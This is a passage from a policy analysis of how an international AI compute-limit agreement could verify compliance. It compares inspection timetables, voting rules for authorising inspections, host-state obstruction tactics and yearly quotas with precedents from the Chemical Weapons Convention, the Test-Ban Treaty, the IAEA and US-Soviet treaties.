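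If a rival noticed a month-long run on its first day, inspectors could arrive before it ended under any of the treaty timetables. Even the Test-Ban Treaty's nine days would leave nearly three weeks of the run remaining.

The 2.9-day runs, which last about 69 hours, are much harder to catch. The five days a host state can take at an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nine days under the Test-Ban Treaty are both too long. At a declared site, the convention's rules could get inspectors inside about 39 hours after the notice. The INF procedure would take at most 49 hours, and the IAEA's 24 hours would leave the most time before a run ends.

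However, those figures start from the notice or, in MIRI's draft, from the council's call, so they leave out the time needed for detection. The power-monitoring method that Kimpson and colleagues tested caught disguised training most reliably with a full day of readings. If detection took 24 of the 69 hours and access under MIRI's draft took another 24, the two governments would have 21 hours to study the evidence, argue about it and vote. That looks optimistic, because Carla Freeman has observed that Chinese officials may need days to agree on a position, and the American government is not always faster.

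A 6.9-hour run would end before inspectors could arrive from abroad under any of these timetables. Only the IAEA's two-hour rule is short enough, and it applies only when inspectors are already on the site. Forbidden post-training on 100,000 chips could take 42 minutes, so even two hours is too long. An inspectorate would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously.

Inspectors would have more time if an operator used fewer chips, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips. But a cluster that small uses much less electricity and is easier to hide in an ordinary building, so detecting it would probably take longer too.

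This comparison favors inspectors in another way. An operator can pause a training run in minutes, save a snapshot and use the chips to answer users' questions. Every notice period in the treaties is long enough for that, so a team that arrives during a forbidden run will probably not see it running. A fast arrival can still interrupt the run, leaving the operator with an unfinished model. To continue training, the operator needs either another large cluster or a way to restart after the inspectors leave. Preventing a restart would require inspectors to stay or the chips to remain off.

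Interrupting a month-long training run is very useful three days in but achieves little at the end. Speed still affects what inspectors can find after a run is over. A team that arrives within a day has some chance of seeing cabling that staff have not had time to change. A team that arrives after five days can still count the chips, but the job logs may be gone unless someone outside the site has copies.

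### What fast dispatch requires

An inspectorate can meet a 24-hour deadline only if it has most things ready before anyone suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a standing list of inspectors for challenge inspections, chosen from the routine staff and long enough to allow for rotation and absences. Before a state files a request, it may ask the director-general whether the staff can act on it immediately. Checking first is sensible because a request that nobody can carry out for a week would mainly warn the host state.

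Transport needs similar preparation. Under the Test-Ban Treaty's protocol, states must choose points of entry from which a team can reach any possible inspection area within 24 hours. They must also issue a standing clearance number for chartered aircraft, so that nobody has to negotiate overflight permission during a crisis. But the inspectorate still has to send the host state a flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft leaves the last airfield outside the country. Six hours' notice plus almost any flight takes longer than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 chips. Teams responding to such runs would need a base inside the host state and visas issued in advance.

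Equipment can also delay a team. The same protocol calls for an agreed list of instruments, which the inspectorate keeps, calibrates and seals in advance. The host state may check the seals at the point of entry and turn away anything that is not on the list. For an AI inspection, the equipment would probably include power meters, blank storage for logs and perhaps trusted computers for reruns. An operator has good reason to fear connecting a foreign device to its network, since the device could copy the model weights under inspection. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on the designs and test them long before the first inspection, or the host state could reasonably refuse the equipment when the team arrives.

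Qualified people may be the scarcest resource. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, but AI companies would want to hire the same people that an AI inspectorate needed. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this rule already makes it lose expertise.

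Governments could afford to close the pay gap. Forty people, the largest team that the Test-Ban Treaty normally allows, would cost $20 million a year at $500,000 each, or about 6% of the 2025 price of 10,000 H100s. Not every inspector has to be a senior engineer, since trained technicians can count chips, trace cables and check seals. The obstacle is mainly political, because governments would have to pay some staff of an international body several times the usual salary. Keeping the staff up to date might be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a specialist who left the industry would need regular retraining.

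Nationality rules could shrink the pool further. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Test-Ban Treaty lets nationals of the requesting state or the host state join the team. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, a commentary on the Test-Ban Treaty, the purpose is to keep inspections objective and avoid any appearance of favouritism. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site under such a rule, the team could include no American or Chinese nationals, though those two countries have most of the world's experience with large training runs. MIRI's draft has no such ban but requires both sides to approve the inspectors. Bilateral treaties let the parties inspect each other 95% of the time in the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, which cover 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

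Stationing inspectors at the sites would eliminate travel time but require far more staff. Under the INF treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, monitoring one gate and watching every truck that left. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so having four inspectors on duty at each of 100 training sites would require some 2,000 staff, compared with the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors worldwide.

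## Who can order an inspection and who can block it

An inspection team with visas, sealed instruments and an aircraft on standby still needs authorisation to visit a site. Depending on the agreement, this may require a vote by a council of states, a decision by one official, or only a meter reading. The authorisation rule determines whether a suspected state and its friends can block an inspection before it begins. It also affects speed, because a council that takes four days to vote can cancel out the time saved by having inspectors ready to fly within hours.

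### Four ways to authorise a visit

Under a green-light rule, an inspection goes ahead only if enough council members vote for it, while under a red-light rule it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The difference matters most when governments are undecided. A member that abstains, misses the meeting or is still waiting for instructions from its capital helps the host state under a green-light rule and the requesting state under a red-light rule.

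The other two designs need no vote. An agreement can let the head of the inspectorate order an inspection when the staff's own analysis gives a reason for one. Or it can make inspections automatic whenever a measured signal, such as a site's power use, crosses a set level.

The IAEA's visits under the Additional Protocol are close to inspections ordered by the inspectorate's head, because no council votes on them. The head of the OPCW has no such power. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the then director-general reminded member states that the staff "cannot initiate any investigation" and can only respond to requests. Arms control offers no real precedent for automatic inspections.

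### Counting the votes

The best-known red-light rule is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Any member may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The director-general checks that the request contains the required details and starts preparing the visit. The executive council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members and a finding that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Its deliberations may not delay the inspection.

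Stopping an inspection takes votes from 31 of the council's 41 members. Neither the requesting state nor the host state may vote. Because the threshold is a share of all members, not just those voting, excluding a state has the same effect as counting it in favour of the inspection, according to Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts. Greengarden calculates that eleven members can keep a request alive by declining to oppose it. If both parties to the dispute sit on the council, they count towards the eleven, so nine others are enough. The inspection also goes ahead if the council fails to meet in time, which could easily happen, since in 2002 many of its delegates were based in Brussels rather than The Hague.

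The rule is unusually favourable to inspections, even within its own treaty. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the council needs a two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes, to act on other matters of substance. If challenge inspections required the same majority, 14 states could block one.

The Test-Ban Treaty has a green-light rule, under which at least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for an inspection. Any 22 members can therefore prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, but China would not accept the text without a higher threshold, and 30 was the compromise. Once inspectors are at work, a red-light rule applies. They must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all council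 members votes to end it.

For any green-light rule, the number of states that can block an inspection is

blocking states = council members − votes needed + 1

Under MIRI's September 2025 draft, an inspection needs eight votes from a council of 15, so eight members can block it by withholding their votes. Six members can also block it by staying away, even if the other nine support it, because Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* requires two-thirds of the members to be present. The draft doesn't exclude the host state or the requesting state from the vote, so a suspected member can join the boycott. Article X also lets the council consider an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, without a request from any state, but the council must still vote.

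Under MIRI's November draft, the United States and China would be the only members of the council, and either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The rule would work much better for inspecting third countries, since a government in Europe or the Gulf would have no vote to protect a site that worried both Washington and Beijing. But the United States and China hold most of the relevant chips.

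### Going through the Security Council or the IAEA's board

Some agreements have no inspection council, and one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectorate either. Under its Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which can then decide to investigate. That decision needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

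Russia was the first state to use this route. In October 2022 it complained that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine and proposed a commission of all 15 council members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes. If it had received enough votes, the United States could still have blocked it alone.

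The IAEA's special inspections appear at first to be ordered by an official. Their legal basis is the standard safeguards agreement, which the agency published in 1972 and most states without nuclear weapons have signed in some form. Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection if the agency considers that the information a state has provided, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. In early 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the agency's board of governors confirmed that this right covers undeclared places as well as declared ones.

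Paragraph 77 considerably weakens the right by requiring the agency to consult the state first and to obtain access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the dispute can go to the 35-member board, which can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it. The board decides by a majority of the votes cast, or 18 if all members vote. The director-general can therefore ask for a special inspection, but a reluctant state can insist on a board decision.

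Special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been very rare. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to clarify what its predecessor had done, and North Korea refused one in 1993. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria let inspectors see the site once, then refused them access to related sites for years. American diplomats publicly raised the possibility of a special inspection in 2010, but the IAEA never demanded one.

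| Route | Who votes | What an inspection needs | Fewest states that can stop it by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 41 members, minus the two parties | No approval | 31 |
| Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | 51 members | 30 votes | 22 |
| MIRI's September draft | 15 members | 8 votes, with 10 members present | 8, or 6 if they stay away |
| MIRI's November draft | United States and China | Both votes | 1 |
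| Biological Weapons Convention | 15 members of the Security Council | 9 votes and no veto | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members |
| IAEA special inspection, if the state objects | 35 board members | Majority of votes cast | 18, if all members vote |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nobody | Decision by the agency | None |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody | Signal above the set level | None |

### Why governments want a veto

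The main argument for consent rules is that powerful states will not join an agreement without them. China's position in the test-ban negotiations and an American decision in 1987 are some evidence for this. American negotiators of the INF treaty had demanded the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. When Moscow showed signs of agreeing, Washington dropped the demand, largely because its own agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors at sensitive American sites.

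On the other hand, all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection anywhere and gives no state a veto. Great powers can therefore accept a red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. But they might not accept one for AI, where the sites are among their most valuable commercial and military assets. They may also have accepted the chemical rule more readily because they expected nobody to use it against them.

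Defenders of consent rules also fear abuse, and Russia's 2022 complaint illustrates the danger. If the Security Council had used a red-light rule with a three-quarters threshold, stopping the investigation would have taken 12 of 15 votes. Only three states voted against it, so the investigation would have gone ahead with the support of two governments. Some of the ten abstainers would presumably have voted no if abstaining had helped Russia, but a red-light rule depends on such governments voting no within hours.

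Espionage is a related worry. In 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The temptation would be greater at a training site, because a small drive could hold the model weights, the most valuable thing in the building. A state could also request inspections to slow down a competitor. If 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million in 2025 and last four years, each idle day costs their owner roughly $210,000. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may last up to 84 hours. If an AI inspection kept the chips idle for that long, it would cost the operator about $750,000, or ten times as much at a site with 100,000 chips.

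Treaties can penalise abusive inspection requests without giving the host state a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its council to review every challenge inspection afterwards. If the council finds that the request was abusive, it considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. The Test-Ban Treaty allows harsher penalties. Its council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections and bar it from the council for a time. Suspension would probably deter a great power more than a bill, since even $7.5 million is little to pay for slowing a rival's largest data centre. A yearly quota also limits the damage a hostile state can do.

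Barring the requesting and inspected states from voting is a popular safeguard, but its effect depends on the voting rule. It makes an inspection harder to block under the chemical convention's red-light rule, where the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under a green-light rule, where the council must approve the inspection, it can make approval harder if the threshold stays fixed. For example, if both states have seats on MIRI's 15-member council, the requesting state supplies one of the 8 votes needed and must win 7 from the 13 uninvolved members. If neither state could vote and the threshold stayed at 8, the inspection would need 8 of those 13. Negotiators who exclude both states from a green-light vote should therefore also lower the threshold, in this case to 7.

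Penalties and quotas work better against frivolous requests than against espionage, since a spy can work just as well during a justified inspection. A veto is also a poor protection against spying, because it stops honest inspections along with dishonest ones. Rules about what inspectors may see and carry can address spying directly.

### Why nobody has used the chemical treaty's challenge inspection

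The chemical convention's rule makes it very hard to block a challenge inspection. Yet no state requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW still trains inspectors for them.

States have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in its early years, and Cuba accused the United States over the base at Guantanamo Bay. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites they said were part of a chemical weapons programme. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. At least twelve council members had condemned Syria's attacks and supported the airstrikes, so Syria's supporters could not have gathered 31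 votes against an inspection.

A state may hold back from requesting an inspection because it has to explain its suspicion, which may rest on a spy's report or an intercepted call. The treaty requires only a concern and sets no standard of evidence, but inspectors need precise information to search a large site. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected that anything a state told the council would reach member governments and probably leak.

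The risk of retaliation also deters requests, since the accused state can demand an inspection in return. Greengarden suggests that several states file a request together so that no single government becomes the obvious target. But the OPCW can inspect any of them, and a hostile state could request an inspection of the one with the most to hide.

Inspectors who arrive late or search the wrong building may find no violation, and the accused government can present their report as proof of innocence. The treaty allows another request later, but a state whose accusation was wrong, or appeared to be, will find it harder to persuade others the next time.

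Diplomatic custom adds to the difficulty. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and its reading seems better supported. The treaty says that states "should, whenever possible" consult first, without affecting their right to request an inspection, and the negotiators chose this wording over a firmer "shall". Even so, Tucker's participants thought many governments would take a request without prior consultation as an insult. Consultation also warns a guilty state and gives it time to clean up.

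The OPCW also investigated through ad hoc missions, which carried less stigma, sending staff to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. According to Trapp, the organisation usually treated failures to follow the treaty's rules as gaps in implementation, to avoid political hostility. That worked for late declarations and missing laws, but much less well after the Syrian attacks and the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, which split the council along political lines.

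Deterrence cannot fully explain the lack of requests, because the attacks in Syria show that the threat of inspection did not keep everyone honest. Jonathan Tucker, the workshop's editor, saw the problem as self-reinforcing, since each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one more of a political event and raises the burden of proof on the state that requests it.

In July 2026, the United States told the OPCW council that inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access in Sudan, whose army it accuses of using chemical weapons in 2024, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The army denies the accusation. The United States also rejected a Sudanese national committee as a substitute for outside inspectors. Under the treaty, it could have filed a formal request for an inspection that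 day.

The council has instead been handling Sudan under paragraph 4 of Article IX, according to an October statement by the European Union that appears in Lebanon24's *ملف كيماوي السودان أصبح قضية قائمة*. That paragraph covers requests for clarification, while paragraph 8 covers challenge inspections. A state should answer a paragraph 4 request within ten days. Members were already exchanging letters about Sudan under Article IX in October 2025. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November 2026 that her staff had still received no detailed information.

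The same day, member states chose five other African countries for the council's next term, so Sudan will lose its seat in 2027 (allAfrica, *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). Sanctions and the loss of a seat are punishments that don't get an inspector to a suspected factory. The Washington Post, which published documents about the alleged programme in September, noted that proof would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). By early December 2026 no government had publicly announced a request for a challenge inspection in Sudan or anywhere else, so the mechanism appears to remain unused after 29 years.

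Most of these deterrents would be stronger for AI. The United States and China would probably base their suspicions about each other's training sites on secret sources. Retaliation would be nearly certain between two powers with comparable programmes. Inspectors would also be more likely to find nothing, because weights and logs can be deleted much faster than traces of sarin disappear.

### Inspections that start automatically

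Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing from an Uppsala University research project, propose an international AI inspectorate that could inspect without any state making an accusation. Its monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies supply voluntarily. Unusual computing activity would automatically give the inspectorate a right to inspect. The researchers argue that verification can't depend on a state being willing to accuse, because states have historically not requested challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power.

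One dataset covers 99 provisions for checking compliance in arms control agreements. In multilateral agreements, 47% of the provisions rely on inspectors from an international body, compared with 5% in bilateral agreements. Such bodies use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis of the same data, found that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge inspections but only 21% of all provisions. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when the two sides are adversaries.

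That inference is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and challenge inspections mostly appear in multilateral treaties, which tend to have institutions anyway. The data describe what agreements provide for, so they can't show why governments leave a right unused. The point about patrons has to rest on individual cases such as Syria. Under the chemical convention, a patron's vote could not have stopped an inspection there, but the patron could have given other governments reasons not to request one.

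The Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to the proposed design. Its network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories sends data to all members, but states judge what a signal means, request inspections and vote on them. An automatic trigger would replace those judgements with a formula, which someone would have to write.

#### Who sets the level

A level written into the treaty will soon be out of date because AI changes so quickly. If a council sets the level instead, states that expect to be inspected can vote for a high one, reopening the argument over consent in a technical committee. In a two-member council that must agree, either member could keep an outdated level in place indefinitely.

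Another way is to extend the director-general's thirty-day emergency power over MIRI's FLOP thresholds to the trigger level, which would keep the level current. But the director-general could then start an inspection by lowering the level to just below a particular site's readings, so the agreement would have to forbid changes aimed at a single site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers.

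#### False alarms

Kimpson and colleagues tested a power detector that detected 87% of disguised runs over a full day, with a 1% false-alarm rate. If an agreement covered 100 sites, the detector judged each once a day, and the 1% rate applied to every judgement, honest sites would set off about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If one site-day in a thousand involved forbidden training, the detector would correctly flag 87 of every 100,000 site-days and wrongly flag 999, so only 8% of the alarms would be real.

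No inspectorate could send a team every day, and host states would rightly object to daily visits. If a second detector performed as well as the first and their errors were unrelated, requiring both to trigger would reduce false alarms to about four a year across the 100 sites. It would also reduce the share of disguised runs that set off an alarm to about 76%. In practice, errors are often related, since cooling equipment with a misleading rhythm will cause errors in the same detector every day.

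Waiting for a second day of readings from one detector would be simpler but too slow to catch some training runs. Two days of readings plus 24 hours for access take 72 hours, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes only about 69 hours.

The detector also reacts to any training, including the smaller runs that MIRI's drafts would permit. A useful trigger would therefore have to compare readings with declarations, and react when a site that declared only inference appears to be training or when a declared run lasts much longer than it should.

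#### Disputes over the data

A host state that cannot vote against an inspection can still argue that a meter was faulty, that the inspectorate miscalibrated it, or that a foreign intelligence service hacked it to get inspectors into the building. Any of these could be true, so experts would need to examine the meter, but the agreement would have to require the inspection to proceed in the meantime, or a complaint about the data would work as a veto. Missing readings would also have to count as an alarm, at least after a few hours, or an operator could avoid inspection by cutting a cable.

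Even a well-designed inspection trigger depends on metering, so it works best at declared sites. Grid data might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but the host state's utility would usually supply those data. For a smaller hidden cluster, the inspectorate would still depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and a state willing to request an inspection.

### When one of two powers suspects the other

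Suppose the United States and China have an agreement that uses MIRI's limits, and American analysts suspect that a declared Chinese site with 10,000 H100s has started a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The case would be the same with the countries reversed. If detection and access each take a day, that again leaves 21 hours to decide.

If the United States and China are the only members and the United States asks to inspect a Chinese site, every voting rule either lets China veto the inspection or lets the United States inspect on demand. China can block the inspection under the consensus rule in MIRI's November draft. It can also do so under majority rule, because a majority of two is two. If the agreement excludes China from the vote, the United States decides alone, and if it excludes both, nobody is left to vote. Under a red-light rule with a three-quarters threshold, stopping the inspection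 would take both votes, and the United States would not vote to stop it.

Once other states are involved, an inspection can depend on their votes. If Britain and France support the United States and Russia supports China in the 15-member council of MIRI's September draft, the United States has three votes and needs five more from the ten elected members. China and Russia can block the inspection if six of those ten withhold their votes, or if they and four other members stay away, leaving the council short of the ten members it needs. Under the draft, the council must also seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours before it votes. If that applies to inspections, the delay alone is longer than the 21 hours available.

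The Test-Ban Treaty's council could take 96 hours to decide on an inspection, and a request to the Security Council would face China's veto. An IAEA-style special inspection would begin with consultations between the inspectorate and China, followed by a board vote if they failed. The chemical convention's red-light procedure would fit, since an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and the team can prepare during that time. But it needs a large council whose members don't all depend on China or the United States, and those two governments may not want to give other countries that much influence.

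An inspection ordered by the inspectorate's head could start within an hour, if the head were willing to order it. Under MIRI's September draft, the council appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority for four years, renewable once. Six of its 15 members could therefore block a second term for a director-general who had embarrassed one of the powers. In a two-member council working by consensus, either power could do so alone. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but the two governments would still have to agree on the appointment and might well choose somebody cautious.

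An automatic trigger could send a team as soon as the day of readings ended, with all 21 hours left. Neither government would have to accuse the other or reveal how it knew. But the trigger would not work if the suspected site were an undeclared warehouse with no meter, and the United States would again have to request an inspection.

For that situation, the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a simpler precedent. Under the INF treaty and START I, each side could inspect the other's listed sites without anyone's permission, up to a fixed number of visits a year. Both sides used these visits routinely, so an inspection did not imply an accusation. That probably explains much of why there were hundreds of START inspections but there have been no challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

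The United States and China could each have a yearly allowance of on-demand visits to the other's data centres, declared or undeclared, alongside triggers at the sites with meters. Neither would have a veto under this arrangement. It would extend the old bilateral practice to unlisted sites, a step Washington backed away from in 1987. Both governments would have to accept that the other could choose an unlisted building, in Virginia or Guizhou, and that no council could stop the visit.

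## How a host state can obstruct an approved inspection

Even where no council can stop an inspection, the host state controls the border, the airspace and the road to the site. Its officials can reject an inspector, delay a visa application, object to an instrument, declare a quarantine or wait for a judge to rule. Most of these powers serve a legitimate purpose, so negotiators can't simply abolish them, but they can limit the delay each one causes.

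MIRI's access article covers only some of these obstacles. The September version, If Anyone Builds It's *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, sets a 24-hour deadline for access, requires both the inspected and requesting states to approve the inspectors, and limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one state. The November draft by Scher and colleagues keeps all three rules. Neither version deals with visas, flights, equipment, emergencies or the rights of the site's owner, and a delay over any of them could use up the 24 hours.

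### Approving the inspectors

The approval clause protects the host state against spies, a real worry when the best-qualified inspectors may have worked for a competitor. The requesting state worries instead that the team will be too friendly to the host.

Neither draft sets a deadline for approval or covers the case where the host approves nobody. A host could also accept the technicians who count chips and reject the one engineer who can read a job log. The drafts call for lists of approved inspectors, which suggests approval in advance, but nothing stops a state from removing a name after the council has voted. If the council acts on its own staff's analysis, there is no requesting state, and the article doesn't specify who gives the second approval.

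Iran has shown how a state can use its right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, having removed another shortly before. According to *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023), this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran cited Article 9 of that agreement, as Iran International reported. The agency's board took no action at its November meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

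Iran removed much of the expertise that made IAEA visits useful without having to refuse any, because the agency could still send other inspectors. An AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable to this tactic because it would have fewer specialists to begin with.

States can also reject all inspectors of a given nationality. Armenia has said since July 2020 that it cannot accept Turkish military inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). If China rejected everyone from countries allied with the United States, it would exclude most of the AI engineers outside the two countries. The U.S. Code gives the president wide discretion to object to chemical weapons inspectors. The president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that an inspector would endanger national security or "economic well-being", and no court may review the objection. Almost any engineer from a rival AI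 company would fit that description.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles last-minute objections to inspectors well. The inspectorate sends every member a list of names, and each person counts as accepted unless the member objects in writing within 30 days. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once a state has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove any listed inspector from that team. The drawback is that a state may have to admit somebody it has just identified as a spy. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by letting the host exclude one person immediately, provided that a replacement with the same skills is already in the country.

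This rule would not have stopped Iran from cutting the list of inspectors between visits. To prevent that, an agreement needs to limit how many inspectors each state can reject. Suppose an inspectorate lists 60 people and the United States and China may each reject 12. Even if they reject different people, 36 remain, enough for three teams of 12. The limit would also have to apply within each specialism, or a state could use all its rejections on the engineers. The inspectorate would then have to recruit and pay many more scarce specialists than it needed, and both governments would have to accept some inspectors they distrusted.

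### Visas, flights and equipment

An inspector on the approved list still needs a visa and a way into the country. In 2023 Iran denied visas to IAEA officials, according to the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement*. Travel was central to the dispute that ended inspections under New START, the American-Russian treaty.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States told Russia it wanted to inspect a site within days. On 8 August Russia "temporarily" withdrew all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows this "in exceptional cases", according to *Russia Notifies US of Temporary Withdrawal of Its Facilities From Inspections* (2022). Russia complained that its own inspectors could not fly to the United States because American allies and partners had closed their airspace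 to Russian aircraft, according to a statement carried in JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). The Arms Control Association reported that Russian officials also complained of trouble getting visas.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* calls Russia's explanation disingenuous, since governments can exempt treaty inspectors from sanctions on flights and visas. That is probably right, but the sanctions gave Russia a plausible complaint, and the treaty had no arrangement that would have removed it. Inspections did not resume before the treaty ended.

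Governments can settle most travel questions in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of receiving the list of inspectors. It also gives inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats, so a host cannot delay a team by detaining a member at the airport. An AI agreement would need the same rules, plus a promise from countries along the route to let inspection flights through. Under these rules, the host could not screen inspectors before each visit, and it could expel but not arrest an inspector it caught copying model weights.

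Equipment checks are harder to settle early. Even with sealed instruments and an agreed equipment list, as under the Test-Ban Treaty, an obstructive host could claim that a seal looked damaged, or that a power meter was no longer the approved device after a software update. An honest host may also have real doubts about a foreign device.

One remedy for disputes over inspection equipment is to store several identical sets in the host country under both sides' seals. When an inspection begins, the host picks one set to take apart at leisure, and the inspectors use another. If the two sides still disagree about an instrument, the inspectors go in without it and the argument continues later. Stored equipment ages, however, and the host's intelligence service has years to look for weaknesses in it.

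### Emergencies and public health

A state can declare a whole visit unsafe instead of objecting to particular people or instruments. The clearest case comes from the Vienna Document, a set of commitments under which 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America exchange military information and accept inspections of areas where troops may be gathering. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) recounts that Russia accepted a Swiss inspection of two border regions in spring 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up near Ukraine.

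On 10 January 2022 Latvia announced an inspection starting in Bryansk, near the border with Ukraine and Belarus. Russia accepted the next day, then cancelled on 21 January, citing a resurgence of COVID-19. Belarus refused another Latvian request on 3 February, also citing infections. By 22 February Russia had more than 100 battalion-sized battle groups near Ukraine, according to the U.S. State Department. Russia invaded two days later and on the same day extended its pause on inspections until 21 March. In May it made the pause indefinite, and the pause was still in place at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025).

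Russia cited COVID-19 to refuse inspections under the Vienna Document, but Latvia's defence ministry said the epidemic had not stopped Russia from mobilising and moving troops. Tajikistan also kept an official COVID-19 pause on inspections through 2024, but accepted one when Greece and the United States asked. The Vienna Document is a political commitment with no legal force, so a refusal broke no treaty. A host could use a loose safety clause in a binding agreement to refuse inspections in the same way, because outsiders cannot easily disprove a health emergency.

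A host could cite a fire, a coolant leak or an electrical fault to keep inspectors out of a data centre. Some of these claims would be true, and inspectors should not have to enter a dangerous building. A sensible test is whether the operator's own staff are working inside. If they are, inspectors can enter under the same safety rules. If the building is too dangerous for anyone, the chips should stay off until inspectors can go in. The November draft already requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can adequately verify. The drawback is that honest operators would lose their computing after a real accident, and perhaps the customers who depend on it. Switching off the chips also erases their working memory, including traces that inspectors might have wanted.

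### Yearly quotas

A quota on inspections protects a state from harassment. At the earlier estimate of $750,000 for an inspection that idles 10,000 H100s, 20 visits a year would cost operators about $15 million, or $150 million at sites with 100,000 chips. New START had a similar limit of 18 inspections a year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

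Inspection quotas can run out early because states tend to need inspections at the same time. On 19 March 2014, the day after Russia declared the annexation of Crimea, the head of its National Nuclear Threat Reduction Center said that an upcoming Ukrainian visit would be the last Vienna Document inspection in Russia that year, because other states had used up the quota (Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014)).

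MIRI's cap applies to all challenge inspections in a state's territory, whoever requests them, so a friendly government could use up the allowance by asking to see harmless sites. A council majority could approve such a request under the September draft, but under the November draft the United States or China could veto a decoy inspection in the other's territory. Even then, a host could use up the allowance by provoking genuine requests, for example by making harmless work at several sites look like training.

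False alarms from automatic triggers could also use up the cap. At the earlier estimate of one false alarm a day across 100 honest sites, a state with that many sites could reach its limit of 20 visits in under three weeks. Raising the cap takes a majority vote under the September draft but consensus under the November draft, so the suspected state could block it.

A better rule would give each requesting state its own allowance, hold a few visits in reserve for emergencies, and not count inspections that find a violation. Visits that follow an automatic alarm need a separate allowance. These changes would weaken the protection against harassment, especially in an agreement with many members. If ten states each had five visits a year, a host could face 50.

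### Sites that a state calls secret

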